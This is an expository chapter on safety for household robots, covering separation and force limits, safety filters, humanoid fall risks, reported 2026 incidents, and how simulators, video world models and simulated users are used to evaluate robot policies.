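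In a narrow kitchen, Ben can hardly get a plate out of the cupboard without coming that close, so the robot keeps stopping. If he stands there chopping onions, it stays stopped. A slower robot would stop less often. At 0.25 m/s, with equally strong brakes, it would need only 0.15 seconds to brake, and the distance would fall to about 0.54 metres. Most of that reduction comes from Ben having less time to walk, since his movement makes up three quarters of the original distance.

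These numbers hold only if the robot detects Ben quickly. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, measured how well four kinds of neural network could find a person in images from a depth camera. The delay between seeing the person and slowing the robot could add nearly 1.4 metres to the required distance, or almost 0.9 seconds at walking speed. The most accurate method located body parts to within 15 centimetres in depth when the person was up to 4 metres from the camera, but its errors could exceed half a metre beyond 5 metres. One of the other methods failed to find the person at all in some poses. The formula has no term for this failure, which matters for a toddler who spends part of the evening under the table.

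### Limiting the force

The second method allows the robot to touch people but keeps its speed low enough that a collision won't hurt. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive this speed step by step from measurements of pain.

They treat the collision as two masses with a spring between them. One mass, m, is the part of the robot that effectively takes part in the impact. The other, M, is the part of the person's body that does. The spring is the person's soft tissue, with stiffness k. When the robot hits at speed v, the tissue compresses until the robot and the body part are moving at the same speed. At that moment the force is greatest, and the energy in the tissue is ½μv², where μ = mM / (m + M). A spring under force F holds energy F² / 2k. Setting the two equal gives the fastest speed at which the force stays within a limit F:

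v = F / √(μk)

Suppose the robot swings an arm with an effective mass of 4 kg into Ana's forearm. ISO/TS 15066 gives a forearm an effective mass of 2 kg, since part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. Suppose also that the tissue stiffness is 40,000 newtons per metre and the limit for steady pressure is 150 newtons. The specification allows at least twice as much force in an impact shorter than half a second, because people tolerate a brief knock better than a sustained squeeze. If the limit is doubled to 300 newtons, the arm may hit her at up to 1.3 m/s.

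If Ana's forearm is against the counter, it can't recoil. Zanella and colleagues handle this case by setting M to infinity, so μ is the robot's 4 kg. With the steady limit of 150 newtons, the permitted speed falls to about 0.38 m/s, less than a third of the previous figure. ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit for a trapped body part but doesn't change the masses in the calculation, and Zanella and colleagues recommend changing both. Kitchens are full of counters, drawers and door frames, so a household robot should probably use the lower speed most of the time.

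The limits come largely from a study at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed slowly on 100 healthy adults until they began to feel pain. The study included no children or frail people. Using adult limits for the toddler would let the robot move faster near her than near an adult. If her forearm had an effective mass of 0.5 kg and everything else stayed the same, the formula would allow 2.25 m/s, because a lighter arm is easier to knock out of the way. The formula also covers only the force at the point of contact, so it leaves out injuries from falls, such as when an older person tolerates the bump but may then fall and break a hip.

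The robot's mass is uncertain too. ISO/TS 15066 estimates it as half the mass of the moving parts plus whatever the robot is carrying, but the real figure depends on the arm's pose and the direction of impact. Zanella and colleagues show that the estimate makes speed limits too low in some poses and too high in others. A robot with spare joints could safely move faster by using poses that make its arm effectively lighter in the direction of a likely collision.

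A robot can also combine the two methods, which would suit a small kitchen. In Bricher and Müller's system, the robot moves at full speed when nobody is near and slows to a speed that meets the force limits when someone comes too close, so it doesn't have to stop. They tested it on an arm tightening three screws on an engine block while a person worked beside it. With the best method of detecting people, the job took over 15% less time than with a standard laser scanner. But they tested only one task with one person, and they describe the work as a feasibility study and say the system shouldn't be deployed yet.

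### Filters that correct the policy

A vision-language-action model doesn't calculate any of these limits, so it may move the robot too fast for a kitchen with a toddler in it. Kungurtsev and colleagues argue that learning can make accidents much rarer but can't guarantee to prevent them, so any guarantee has to come from a separate part of the system based on a physical model. One such part is a *safety filter*, which checks each command from the policy and changes it as little as possible to keep the robot within set limits.

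A common design uses a *control barrier function*, h(x), which gives a number for each state x of the robot and its surroundings. The number is positive when the state is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter requires that

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where dh/dt is how fast h is changing and γ is a positive constant called the gain. When h is large, the robot may approach the limit quickly. As h shrinks, so does the permitted speed, and at the limit the robot may not move any closer.

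Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from people, so h is the distance to the nearest person minus 0.5. If Ana is standing still 0.8 metres away, h is 0.3. With a gain of 1 per second, the robot may approach her at no more than 0.3 m/s. At 0.6 metres, the limit falls to 0.1 m/s.

The filter then looks for the permitted command u that is closest to the policy's command u₀:

minimize ‖u − u₀‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh

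If the policy commands the robot to approach Ana at 0.2 m/s, the filter changes nothing. If the policy commands 0.5 m/s towards her and 0.2 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards her to 0.3 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The robot can therefore keep working near her without stopping completely or needing a new policy.

If the condition holds at every moment, a robot that starts within the limit never crosses it. This is a mathematical guarantee, but it depends on several assumptions. The robot has to locate people accurately. If it overestimates Ana's distance by 15 centimetres, it will stop 35 centimetres from her instead of 50. The filter's physical model also has to predict the robot's motion correctly, and the filter has to run often enough to respond in time as the robot and people move.

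The robot must also always have a command available that satisfies the condition. Suppose Ben walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s from 0.8 metres away. The gap may shrink at no more than 0.3 m/s, so the robot has to back away at 1.3 m/s. A household robot may not be able to move that fast, and if it is standing in a corner, it can't back away at all. No filter can guarantee a minimum distance if the person can approach faster than the robot can back away. In that case, the most the filter can do is stop the robot and reduce the force of the contact.

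### Learned filters for spills and other messes

The filter in the example works because distance is easy to calculate. Writing an equation for when soup will spill is much harder, although anyone can recognize a spill in a picture. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a filter that learns about such hazards from camera images.

The method starts with a *world model*, a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what will happen after each action. The recordings include successes, random movements and failures. The model compresses each image into a list of numbers, z, and predicts how the list will change. A classifier, ℓ(z), then learns to give negative values to failures, such as a bag that has spilled its contents.

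Recognizing a spill is not enough, because by then it is too late. The method uses *reachability analysis* to find the situations from which failure has become unavoidable. It learns a value V that satisfies

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of V(next z) }

The value V(z) of a situation is therefore the lowest ℓ the robot would reach if it did its best to avoid failure from then on. Suppose a glass has started to slide off the robot's tray. It hasn't fallen, so ℓ(z) is still positive, but if every movement ends with the glass on the floor, V(z) is negative. The filter has to act before the glass starts sliding. It can let the policy continue as long as V is well above zero, and otherwise switch to a backup policy trained to keep V high.

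This handles hazards that engineers can't write down, but it gives up the earlier guarantee because the classifier and the world model are both learned and can be wrong. According to *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), the filter relies on the world model's predictions, which become unreliable in situations that the recordings don't cover. The paper's remedy is to treat high uncertainty in the world model as a hazard and steer away from it. In Ana's home, that could make the robot avoid many harmless things, including her furniture.

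*AnySafe* (2025) lets people choose the hazard after training. The user supplies an image of what the robot should avoid, and the filter counts any situation as a failure if its similarity to the image passes a calibrated threshold. Ben could supply a photo of a glass at the edge of the table. This is an appealing way to turn a preference into a limit, but, as with learning from comparisons, the filter might match the wrong feature, such as the tablecloth in the photo instead of the position of the glass.

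### Why an emergency stop can make a robot fall

All these methods treat a stopped robot as a safe one, which is usually correct for an arm bolted to a table. An emergency stop cuts power to the motors, brakes lock the joints, and the arm stays where it is. But a two-legged robot falls if it loses power, because its motors must keep correcting its balance to hold it upright.

Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg), according to a mid-2026 Wall Street Journal report in Mint. Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warned that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you". A rough calculation supports her warning. If the centre of mass of an 80 kg robot drops by 0.7 metres, the fall releases about 550 joules. In the earlier example, a 300-newton impact put about 1.1 joules into Ana's forearm. Not all of the 550 joules would go into one person,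 but even a small fraction would far exceed the limit.

The protective distance of 0.87 metres calculated earlier is enough only if the robot stays where it stops. If a robot 1.7 metres tall falls, it can hit someone almost 1.7 metres from its feet, which helps explain why Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away.

A better emergency stop would have the robot crouch or sit down before the power is cut. But that requires working joints and a working controller, and someone may be pressing the button because one of them has failed. Neura Robotics says its 80 kg humanoid first tries to recover its balance if, for example, a knee stops responding. If it can't, it is supposed to collapse onto itself. Other companies avoid the problem by using wheels instead of legs. Dexmate puts its robot's battery and electronics in the wheeled base, which keeps its center of gravity low. Cobot's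 founder, Brad Porter, says its wheeled robots move at walking speed and don't have a crushing grip.

Some companies focus on preventing emergencies. Nvidia has announced a safety system that runs on Nvidia chips and stops a humanoid when its sensors detect a hazard. Fort Robotics sells software that combines data from the robot's sensors and others in the room, so the robot can respond to where a person is and how they are standing. All of these descriptions come from the companies themselves, and none is evidence of how often the robots fall.

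An expert panel at ISO is working on the risks of robots that lose their balance and expects to publish a standard by mid-2028. Companies may not wait that long. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to be working outside safety cages within 18 months and considers the standards for this far from ready. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and also found that standards lagged behind the technology. Most of the studies were about physical safety, and far fewer were about standards.

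### What went wrong in 2026

Videos of humanoids hitting people or falling over spread widely in 2026. In several cases, a person was controlling the robot or it was probably performing a routine, so the incidents should not all be treated as failures of artificial intelligence.

In a column for Mint, Mala Bhargava describes how a remotely controlled humanoid lost its connection during a live demonstration at the World Robot Conference in Beijing, collapsed on its back and began to jerk about. Staff had to pin it down to switch it off. The main faults were how the robot reacted to losing its signal and how hard it was to turn off, which have little to do with what its policy had learned.

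Bhargava argues that home robots need a physical switch that cuts power to movement without relying on Wi-Fi or the robot's software. That switch would have been suitable in Beijing because the robot was already on the floor. If Ana pressed it while a humanoid was standing over the toddler, the robot could fall and cause the accident she was trying to prevent. Manufacturers could fit a switch that makes a standing robot sit down and cuts the power after a second or two, though the robot might still fall if it couldn't sit down in time.

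Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026), a Romanian newspaper article, describes two more incidents. In China, a humanoid kicked its developer during a demonstration and knocked the remote control out of his hand. He dodged a second kick and was unhurt. The robot finished with something like a bow, which suggests that it was performing a martial-arts routine and he was standing in the wrong place. In an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, a customer pushed a humanoid, which then moved towards him and made kicking movements until staff stopped it. The video doesn't show whether the robot was following a program, reacting to the push through its sensors or being controlled by a remote operator.

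The Wall Street Journal report mentions a humanoid that kicked a small child during a performance in China and another that danced uncontrollably in a restaurant. Dance and combat displays usually follow set routines, so these robots were probably not choosing their movements in response to the people around them. But a routine that continues when a child steps in the way is still dangerous, and a distance limit like those factories use could have stopped it.

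A fall can also create a fire hazard. Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen*, describes a Chinese robot that hit a wall while training for a competition, fell on its back and threw out a shower of sparks. In a home, the sparks might have set fire to a carpet.

In mid-2026, humanoid makers said they knew of nobody their robots had seriously hurt or killed. This is only mildly reassuring, because few humanoids work close to people yet, and those that do are often behind barriers, such as the Plexiglas cage around Agility's robots at one car-parts factory. Nobody can calculate an accident rate without knowing how many hours humanoids have spent near people, and it would take a very large number of hours to show that serious accidents are rare.

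### Handing over a knife

Suppose Ana asks for a knife, and the robot brings it slowly, stops at the right distance and holds it out with the blade towards her. The robot passes every distance test, because the tests measure its distance from Ana and its approach speed, which are the same whether the handle or the blade is in front. Even if the filter counts the knife as part of the robot, the distance is the same, because the knife is equally long either way round.

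This is a *contextual hazard*, a danger that depends on what objects and people are as well as where they are. The force limits partly account for it. The permitted force is the permitted pressure multiplied by the area of contact, and Zanella and colleagues note that tools and sharp objects reduce this area. If the blade's tip touches one square millimetre instead of the usual one square centimetre, the permitted force falls by a factor of 100. In the earlier example, the permitted speed would fall from 1.3 m/s to 1.3 cm/s. But the robot would need to detect that it was holding something sharp and which end faced Ana. The pain study also didn't involve blades, so even 1.3 cm/s may not be safe.

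Factories have a simpler answer, which is to put a guard around the robot. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, the standards expert Nelson Shea says that a job in which the robot handles a knife isn't acceptable for contact with people, even if the robot itself is too weak to hurt anyone. Ana can't keep the robot behind a guard, because she asked for the knife.

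An ordinary filter can handle a hazard once someone has identified it. For a knife, an engineer could define h as the angle between the blade and the direction to the nearest person, minus 90 degrees, and the filter would keep the blade pointing away. It is harder to recognize that a knife needs this rule, a spoon doesn't, and scissors do when open. Vision-language models have learned much of this from the web, so researchers have begun to test how reliably they use it.

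Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues introduced Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark in *Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). They used generative models to turn real scenes and hospital injury reports into situations that a robot should avoid, then tested whether models could judge which behaviour was undesirable. They also gave the models "constitutions", written sets of rules for robots. The highest agreement with the benchmark's judgments, 84.3%, came from using a constitution that a model had generated from the data, rather than rules written by people or no rules at all.

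The model's judgment therefore differed from the benchmark's in roughly one case in six. Some of these cases may be debatable, and a home would present far more easy ones. But the model was judging situations that someone had already described or pictured, while the robot in Ana's kitchen first has to notice that there is something to judge.

A second version, ASIMOV-2.0, comes closer to this. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) uses generated images and videos in which a safe situation becomes unsafe, and tests whether models recognize the danger and when they would step in. It also tests whether they respect a particular robot's limits, such as how much it can lift. Timing matters because even a well-explained warning is useless if it comes after the toddler has pulled the tablecloth.

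In both versions, the model watches or reads about the hazard. *IS-Bench* (2025) instead has models carry out household tasks in a simulator, where their own actions can create new dangers. It has 161 scenarios with 388 safety risks, and it checks whether the model takes each precaution at the right point in the task. For example, the robot has to turn off the stove after frying an egg. A test that checked only whether the egg reached the plate would miss a burner left on.

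The models tested, which included GPT-4o and the Gemini 2.5 series, often failed to take the necessary precautions. Prompting them to think about safety first helped, but often made them less likely to finish the task. Both families of models are now old, so these results are weak evidence of how today's models would score. The trade-off may last longer, because some tasks, such as frying an egg, always involve some risk.

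High scores on all three tests still wouldn't show that a robot would turn the knife round, because the tested models only answer questions or choose high-level actions. LIBERO-PeRM showed that the models that control the arm often ignore instructions about how to hold things. Even a planner with thorough knowledge of knife safety therefore needs either a movement policy that follows its instructions or a filter that enforces them.

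### When someone wants the robot to break a limit

Ana's guests arrive in five minutes, and the robot is crossing the kitchen at 0.3 m/s because a toddler is nearby. Ana tells it to hurry up. The robot should use her preference to decide what to carry first and which way to go, but not how close it may come to the child.

A robot's reward can account for safety by subtracting points for accidents. Suppose Ana's choices have taught the robot that each second saved is worth 1 point, and its designers have set the penalty for a collision at 500 points. If hurrying saves 20 seconds and adds a 2% chance of a collision, the robot gains 20 points and loses an expected 10, so it hurries. A larger penalty would stop it this time, but the trade-off between speed and safety would still depend on how impatient Ana had been in earlier comparisons. A limit enforced by a separate filter doesn't change with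 her impatience. The robot also shouldn't treat her complaints as evidence that the limit is too strict, because the person at risk is the toddler, who hasn't agreed to that risk.

Some limits protect only the person who wants to relax them. If Ben wants his tea handed to him instead of left on the table, he accepts a small risk to himself. In a care home, a robot has to touch someone to help them out of a chair, so it couldn't do the job under a 0.5 metre distance limit. It could switch to a force limit for that person, with their agreement, and keep its distance from everyone else. Adult pain thresholds would be a poor guide for a frail person, so someone who knows the patient should set the force limit beforehand.

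Requests for more caution are different. Kungurtsev and colleagues' care robot may warn its user about the consequences of stopping an activity, but it still has to stop. The same rule would suit almost any request to slow down or move away, and it could apply to guests as well as the robot's owners. The exceptions are cases where stopping immediately would be physically dangerous, as with the hot pan, which the robot should put down out of the toddler's reach before it stops moving.

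## What simulated rooms and simulated people leave out

Simulation lets a manufacturer test whether its robot would hit a toddler without putting a real child at risk. The manufacturer can run the test ten thousand times, moving the chairs between runs. It can also test every new version of the policy on exactly the same scenes, which is hard to arrange in a real kitchen. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduces SIMPLER, a set of simulated test scenes that, on one consumer graphics card, runs about seven times as fast as real trials. Speed matters because, as *X2Real* (2026) points out, developers have many training settings and partly trained policies to compare but a limited number of robots.

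The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between how a policy behaves in simulation and on a physical robot. Because of this gap, a robot trained in simulation may have practised the wrong thing. If the manufacturer also tested it in simulation, the problem may go unnoticed until the robot reaches Ana's kitchen.

### Why a policy that works in simulation drops the glass

Much of the gap between simulation and reality comes from physical contact. A simulator uses a glass's mass, shape and friction against the gripper to calculate whether it will slip, and designers often have to estimate these properties. For SIMPLER, Li, Hsu and colleagues looked up typical densities with Google or GPT-4 and chose friction values to suit each material.

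Suppose a simulator sets the friction coefficient at 0.6 when it is really 0.4. A 300-gram glass weighs about 3 newtons, so each of the gripper's two fingers must press with at least 3 / (2 × 0.6) = 2.5 newtons in simulation, but 3.75 newtons in reality. A policy that has learned to press with 3 newtons, which is enough in simulation, will drop the real glass.

Napkins, tablecloths and soup are harder to simulate than rigid objects because they change shape, and SIMPLER mostly leaves them out. In *Embodied AI in Action*, a report on a panel of engineers, Li, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) warn that a model trained on simulated high-definition images will fail if the real camera has only 800 × 600 pixels. A simulator can also pause while the policy computes, but a real toddler would keep walking during that time.

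*System identification* narrows the gap by adjusting the simulator until it matches recordings of the real robot. Li, Hsu and colleagues replayed recorded commands on a simulated arm. With the real controller's settings, the simulated gripper strayed from the recorded path and missed a drinks can. They then searched for the joint stiffness and damping that minimized the errors in the gripper's position and angle. With those values, the simulated arm picked up the can.

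*Domain randomisation* instead varies the simulator during training, so that the policy has to work under many conditions. If friction varies between 0.3 and 0.8, the robot has to press with at least 5 newtons to hold every glass. That is enough for the real glass, though it might crack a thin wine glass. The method has worked well for walking robots and for robot hands that turn objects in their fingers. But it covers only what the designers thought to vary. If no simulated glass was wet, the policy may not cope with one straight from the sink.

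### Choosing a policy without knowing how often it fails

Suppose a manufacturer tries three policies on real robots and in two simulators, with these success rates:

| Policy | Real robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 45% |
| B | 60% | 45% | 50% |
| C | 40% | 20% | 20% |

Simulator 1 ranks the policies correctly, so the manufacturer would choose A, the best one. But the manufacturer would expect A to fail half the time, when it really fails one time in five. The manufacturer could correct the simulator's estimates by fitting a straight line to the three results, but it needs real trials to do this. The line predicts real success rates of 74%, 68% and 39%, which are still off by up to 8 percentage points.

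Researchers usually report the *Pearson correlation*, which measures how closely the results fit a straight line, with 1 being a perfect fit. The correlation is 0.93 for Simulator 1 and 0.78 for Simulator 2. A high correlation doesn't mean that the simulated and real success rates are equal.

Li, Hsu and colleagues added a second measure, the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV), which reflects how much a wrong ranking matters. Each policy's violation is the largest real difference in success rate between it and any policy the simulator ranks wrongly against it. MMRV is the average of these violations. It is 0 for Simulator 1. Simulator 2 swaps A and B, whose real success rates differ by 0.20, so its MMRV is the average of 0.20, 0.20 and 0, or 0.13. If A had really succeeded 61% of the time, the same swap would hardly matter, and MMRV would be below 0.01.

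On tasks with Google's robot, SIMPLER's simulated results had an average correlation of 0.92 with real-world results across six policies, and a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV, where lower is better) of 0.056. A common alternative, measuring how closely a policy's actions match demonstrations it hasn't seen, did far worse, with a correlation of 0.31 and an MMRV of 0.375. A policy can therefore match human demonstrations closely and still be bad at the task.

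SIMPLER's scenes use photographs of real backgrounds and colours taken from real objects. When the researchers instead averaged over scenes with randomised appearances, the correlation fell to 0.78. Making a scene only partly realistic could also make the results worse. In tests with drawers, adding a real background and realistic drawers but leaving the robot's arm untuned raised MMRV from 0.087 to 0.142. Matching the arm as well lowered it to 0.050.

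SIMPLER also predicted a weakness that the researchers then found on a real robot. A policy called Octo-Base never succeeded with the untuned simulated arm but succeeded 29% of the time with one of the tuned arms, which suggested that the policy was sensitive to the arm's appearance. When the researchers wrapped a real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's performance fell more than that of another policy, RT-1-X.

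The average correlation of 0.92 is less impressive than it looks, because one of the six policies had barely begun training. Even a crude simulator can distinguish a trained policy from an untrained one, which is easier than choosing between two good ones.

Reported agreement between simulated and real results is similar or better for newer simulators. *WorldComposer* (2026), which generates simulated scenes, found a correlation of 0.91 across four types of policy, and simulated success was close to real success. *DREAM* (2026), which reconstructs a real scene in simulation, ranked three policies correctly on both of its tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. A random guess would get such a ranking right one time in six on each task. *DREAM*'s simulated success rates were 7 to 14 points too low in all but one case, much like Simulator 1's.

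### Testing a policy inside generated video

Some researchers now replace the physics simulator with a world model that generates video. The robot's policy receives a real first image and chooses movements. The world model then generates what the cameras would see next, the policy responds to those images, and the cycle repeats. Researchers don't have to enter physical properties such as a napkin's friction, because the model has learned from recordings how things move.

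In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google's video generator Veo 2 to a two-armed tabletop robot. They compared eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and ran more than 1,600 real trials across the study. The video model ranked the versions accurately but predicted success rates that were too low.

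The researchers also altered the scenes with an image generator, then built matching scenes in the laboratory. The video model correctly predicted that the best policy's performance would suffer least from stray toys on the table, more from a differently coloured background, and most from an unfamiliar object to pick up. The correlation between predicted and real success across these changes was 0.86, but with only four kinds of change, a correlation that high could easily arise by chance.

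The most useful result for safety came from scenes that would be dangerous to stage. In one generated video, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and touched a person's hand with its gripper. In another, it was told to close a laptop and did so even though scissors were lying on the keyboard. The researchers recreated these scenes with props, and the real robot did the same things. A manufacturer can therefore learn about a hazard from one generated video, but not how often the robot would do this in a home.

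The generated episodes lasted only eight seconds, while setting Ana's table might take four minutes. Objects sometimes appeared from nowhere when the gripper touched something. Contact with small objects was often unrealistic, which is a problem for a test that involves forks. People also had to watch the videos and judge whether the robot had succeeded.

Later systems have automated the judging. *RoboWorld* (2026) simulated the tests behind RoboArena, a leaderboard based on trials with physical robots, and had GPT-4o score the videos. Across eight policies, its results correlated with the leaderboard at 0.989, and the comparison took 100 hours on one high-end chip. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six RoboArena policies over 90 sessions each and reported a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002. Its test was easier in one respect, because the world model received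 each policy's sequence of actions at the start and the policy never had to respond to a generated image.

A simulator can correlate highly with the standard it is tested against and still misrank the best policies. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested two video models on eight policies, judging the models against the LIBERO simulator rather than real robots. A publicly available model adapted to LIBERO had a correlation of 0.91. The three best policies succeeded 79%, 82% and 85% of the time in LIBERO, but this model gave them about 67%, 69% and 67%, with the best policy slightly below the other two. A developer who relied on it would have picked the wrong policy. PrimeSim's own model ranked all eight correctly and was off by 2.8 points on average, but because it was compared only with another simulator, this doesn't show that its results would match those in a real kitchen.

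The errors go in both directions, so there is no standard correction. Veo made tasks look too hard, while both video models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made them look too easy. *ProWorld* (2026) warns that invented interactions can raise the apparent success rate and hide real failures. For example, a model trained on few failed grasps may show a glass rising with the gripper when the glass should have slipped. To address this, ProWorld adds failed attempts to the training data. Saving computation can also make results less accurate. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some models no longer ranked three policies in their real order when they generated images in only two steps.

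*Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, overstates the case for household robots when it says that video world models can serve as "high-fidelity verification tools" before a robot is deployed. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) argues that a test model should preserve the ranking of policies, their success rates and their risks, but most of the evidence so far concerns the ranking. Another survey, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), says that the agreement between simulated and real results depends on which policies the researchers tried. A model tuned on familiar policies may misrank a new one that gets into unfamiliar situations or exploits a flaw in the generated video.

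### Three stand-ins for a person

These simulators mainly have to reproduce rooms and objects. A household robot also needs someone to serve, and researchers use three kinds of *simulated user* to stand in for that person.

Habitat 3.0, a simulator that Meta released in 2023, fills apartments with humanoid figures. In one task, a robot has to find a figure and follow it at a safe distance, and in another, the two tidy up together. The figures walk and reach realistically, but a program decides where they go. A simulated toddler would dart under the table only if someone had programmed her to. Habitat 3.0 also lets a real person control the figure with a keyboard or a virtual-reality headset, which avoids part of this problem but loses much of the speed of simulation.

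The second kind imitates an annotator. B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark by Lee, Smith and colleagues, tests methods that learn from comparisons, like those Ana might use. A program with access to the true reward chooses between two recordings. It can choose using the Bradley-Terry formula, pick the wrong recording at a fixed rate, give more weight to the end of a recording, or skip the pair when both are bad. The programmed users in PREC's tests were a simple version of this.

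Such programs are useful for checking whether a method handles careless mistakes, which are random and tend to cancel out. If an annotator picks the wrong recording 10% of the time and sees the same pair nine times, the majority will be wrong less than once in a thousand. But Ana's choices to protect the sleeping toddler weren't random mistakes, so asking her again only increased the robot's confidence in the wrong explanation. If the programmed annotator chooses using only features the robot already has, the test can't reveal this problem.

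The third kind is a language model that plays the user and answers the robot's questions. It can say much more than a scripted figure, and its answers are harder to predict.

### Cooking with copies and with people

The clearest evidence that the choice of partner matters comes from *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn points together by making and serving soup. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll et al. (2019) built a simplified version to study how AI agents cooperate with people.

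Developers often train game-playing agents with copies of themselves, which requires no human data. In one study, these agents scored very well together. When paired with a program that had learned to imitate human players, however, they did significantly worse than agents designed to play with that program. The pattern was the same with real people, though weaker.

One likely reason is that copies develop habits that suit only each other. Suppose both copies learn to walk clockwise round the counter. They never meet, so neither learns to give way, and the agent will keep bumping into a person who walks the other way. Carroll and colleagues found that the better agents gained their advantage by adapting to what the person did.

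Training with a variety of partners is an improvement only if the partners want different things. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that had trained with many partners whose skill and habits differed. When it met a player who wanted to make tomato soup, it ignored the tomatoes and added onions, producing mixed soups that were worth nothing. The paper's remedy is to include partners who prefer tomatoes even when onion soup scores better. For Ana's robot, that would mean training with simulated users who want the slow way or the old plates, although the designers would still have to think of those preferences.

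*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent called CoMeDi with partners that followed different conventions. In a study where people played in a ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only agent to beat the average score people got with an expert human partner. The result is encouraging because it comes from real players, but it covers one kitchen and is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). *BCR-DRL* (2024) instead tested its agents with partners cloned from recorded human play. These tests are cheaper and easier to repeat, but the clones can't react in ways that the recordings don't contain.

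### A simulated user who answers questions

A robot that asks questions needs someone to answer them during training. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (Mi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called REAL, in which Gemini 3 Flash plays the user. The model receives a profile of what the user wants and tracks what the robot has done and seen. It might say, "Can you help me move a book?", then explain which book if the robot asks.

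REAL's planner is a vision-language model small enough for a robot with limited computing power. It was trained first to imitate successful examples, then in simulation, with rewards for making progress and for asking questions when similar objects could be confused. The benchmark has 241 tasks, of which 65 begin with an ambiguous request. Training in simulation raised the planner's success rate on these 65 from 36.9% to 56.9%, compared with 53.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the commercial models. That lead is only two tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro did better on each of the other three kinds of task. REAL's planner had also been trained with the same simulated user that was later used to test it.

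Without retraining the planner, the researchers moved it to a physical robot with two arms and wheels. A separate vision-language-action model, trained on 980 teleoperated recordings, controlled the arms. The robot completed 78.3% of 60 household tasks and 55.0% of those with ambiguous requests, close to the 56.9% in simulation.

That closeness is weak evidence that the simulator was accurate. For two other kinds of task, success rose from 33.9% in simulation to 100% on the robot, and from 41.7% to 80.0%, so the physical tests were probably easier. The averages imply about 20 physical trials of each kind, so 55.0% is only about 11 successes. The simulator also carried out the planner's movements with simple programmed steps, whereas the real arms opened a door or drawer in only 63.3% of attempts.

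Rewarding questions in simulation evidently didn't teach the robot to ask when it most needed to. In physical tasks with ambiguous requests, it asked 0.55 questions per task, fewer than the 0.90 and 0.70 in the other two kinds of physical task. Mi and colleagues list missing questions among the causes of failure.

They also acknowledge that their simulated user wants only objects that are in the scene and gives answers tied to what the robot has been doing. Real people may add a new goal halfway through or show what they want without saying it. Ana might remember that one guest can't eat nuts, or glance at the white plates while the robot is holding the blue ones.

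### Better physics and the wrong person

Suppose a robot chooses the right plates 60% of the time by guessing, so it learns in simulation to ask. The simulated user always answers correctly, and the robot scores 100%. Ana, a real user, ignores a quarter of its questions because she is on the phone, and the robot then guesses. She answers the rest correctly 90% of the time. The robot's success rate at her house is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 82.5%. Simulating the plates' weight and friction exactly would not change either success rate. The simulated test can't reveal the error because it uses the same simulated user as the training.

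Testing on a physical robot doesn't solve this problem by itself. Dorbala and Manocha (2026), in *Deploying Foundation Models for Embodied Navigation*, taught a robot to find things that people move around during the day, such as a wallet. They built a simulation of their laboratory and moved objects between rooms according to routines "inspired by human habits". On a real robot, knowing these routines raised success from 57.5% to 80.0% when objects followed fixed routes. But the researchers invented the routines, so the test doesn't show that the robot could learn where a real person leaves their wallet. Success also rose from 37.5% to 50.0% when objects moved at random. There was no routine to learn in that case, so some of the improvement must have come from something else, or from chance.

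Engineers can measure how fast someone walks or how far a child can reach, and a scripted figure with those measurements may be good enough to test whether a robot keeps its distance. It is much less suitable for testing whether the robot does what someone wants. Using one language model to simulate the user in training and another in testing would make the two simulated users more independent, but both may be more patient and better at explaining themselves than a real person with guests at the door.

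### Fitting simulated people to real ones

Models of people can learn from data, just as system identification fits a simulated arm to a real one. The evidence supports this approach up to a point. In *Overcooked*, agents designed around a model of human play did better both with the model and with real people. The Minecraft assistant in AssistanceZero, which also relied on a model built partly from recordings of people, did well with real players.

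But a robot's model of a person may have to match that person closely. Carroll and colleagues also tried an algorithm that planned its moves around a model of its partner, and it did better only when its partner was that exact model. A model of the average household might therefore help a robot little with Ana, and might even lead it to get in Ben's way. People also adapt to their partners, as drivers did when they gradually stopped yielding to the car designed to influence them. Recordings of someone working with last year's robot, or with another person, may therefore not show how they would treat a new robot.

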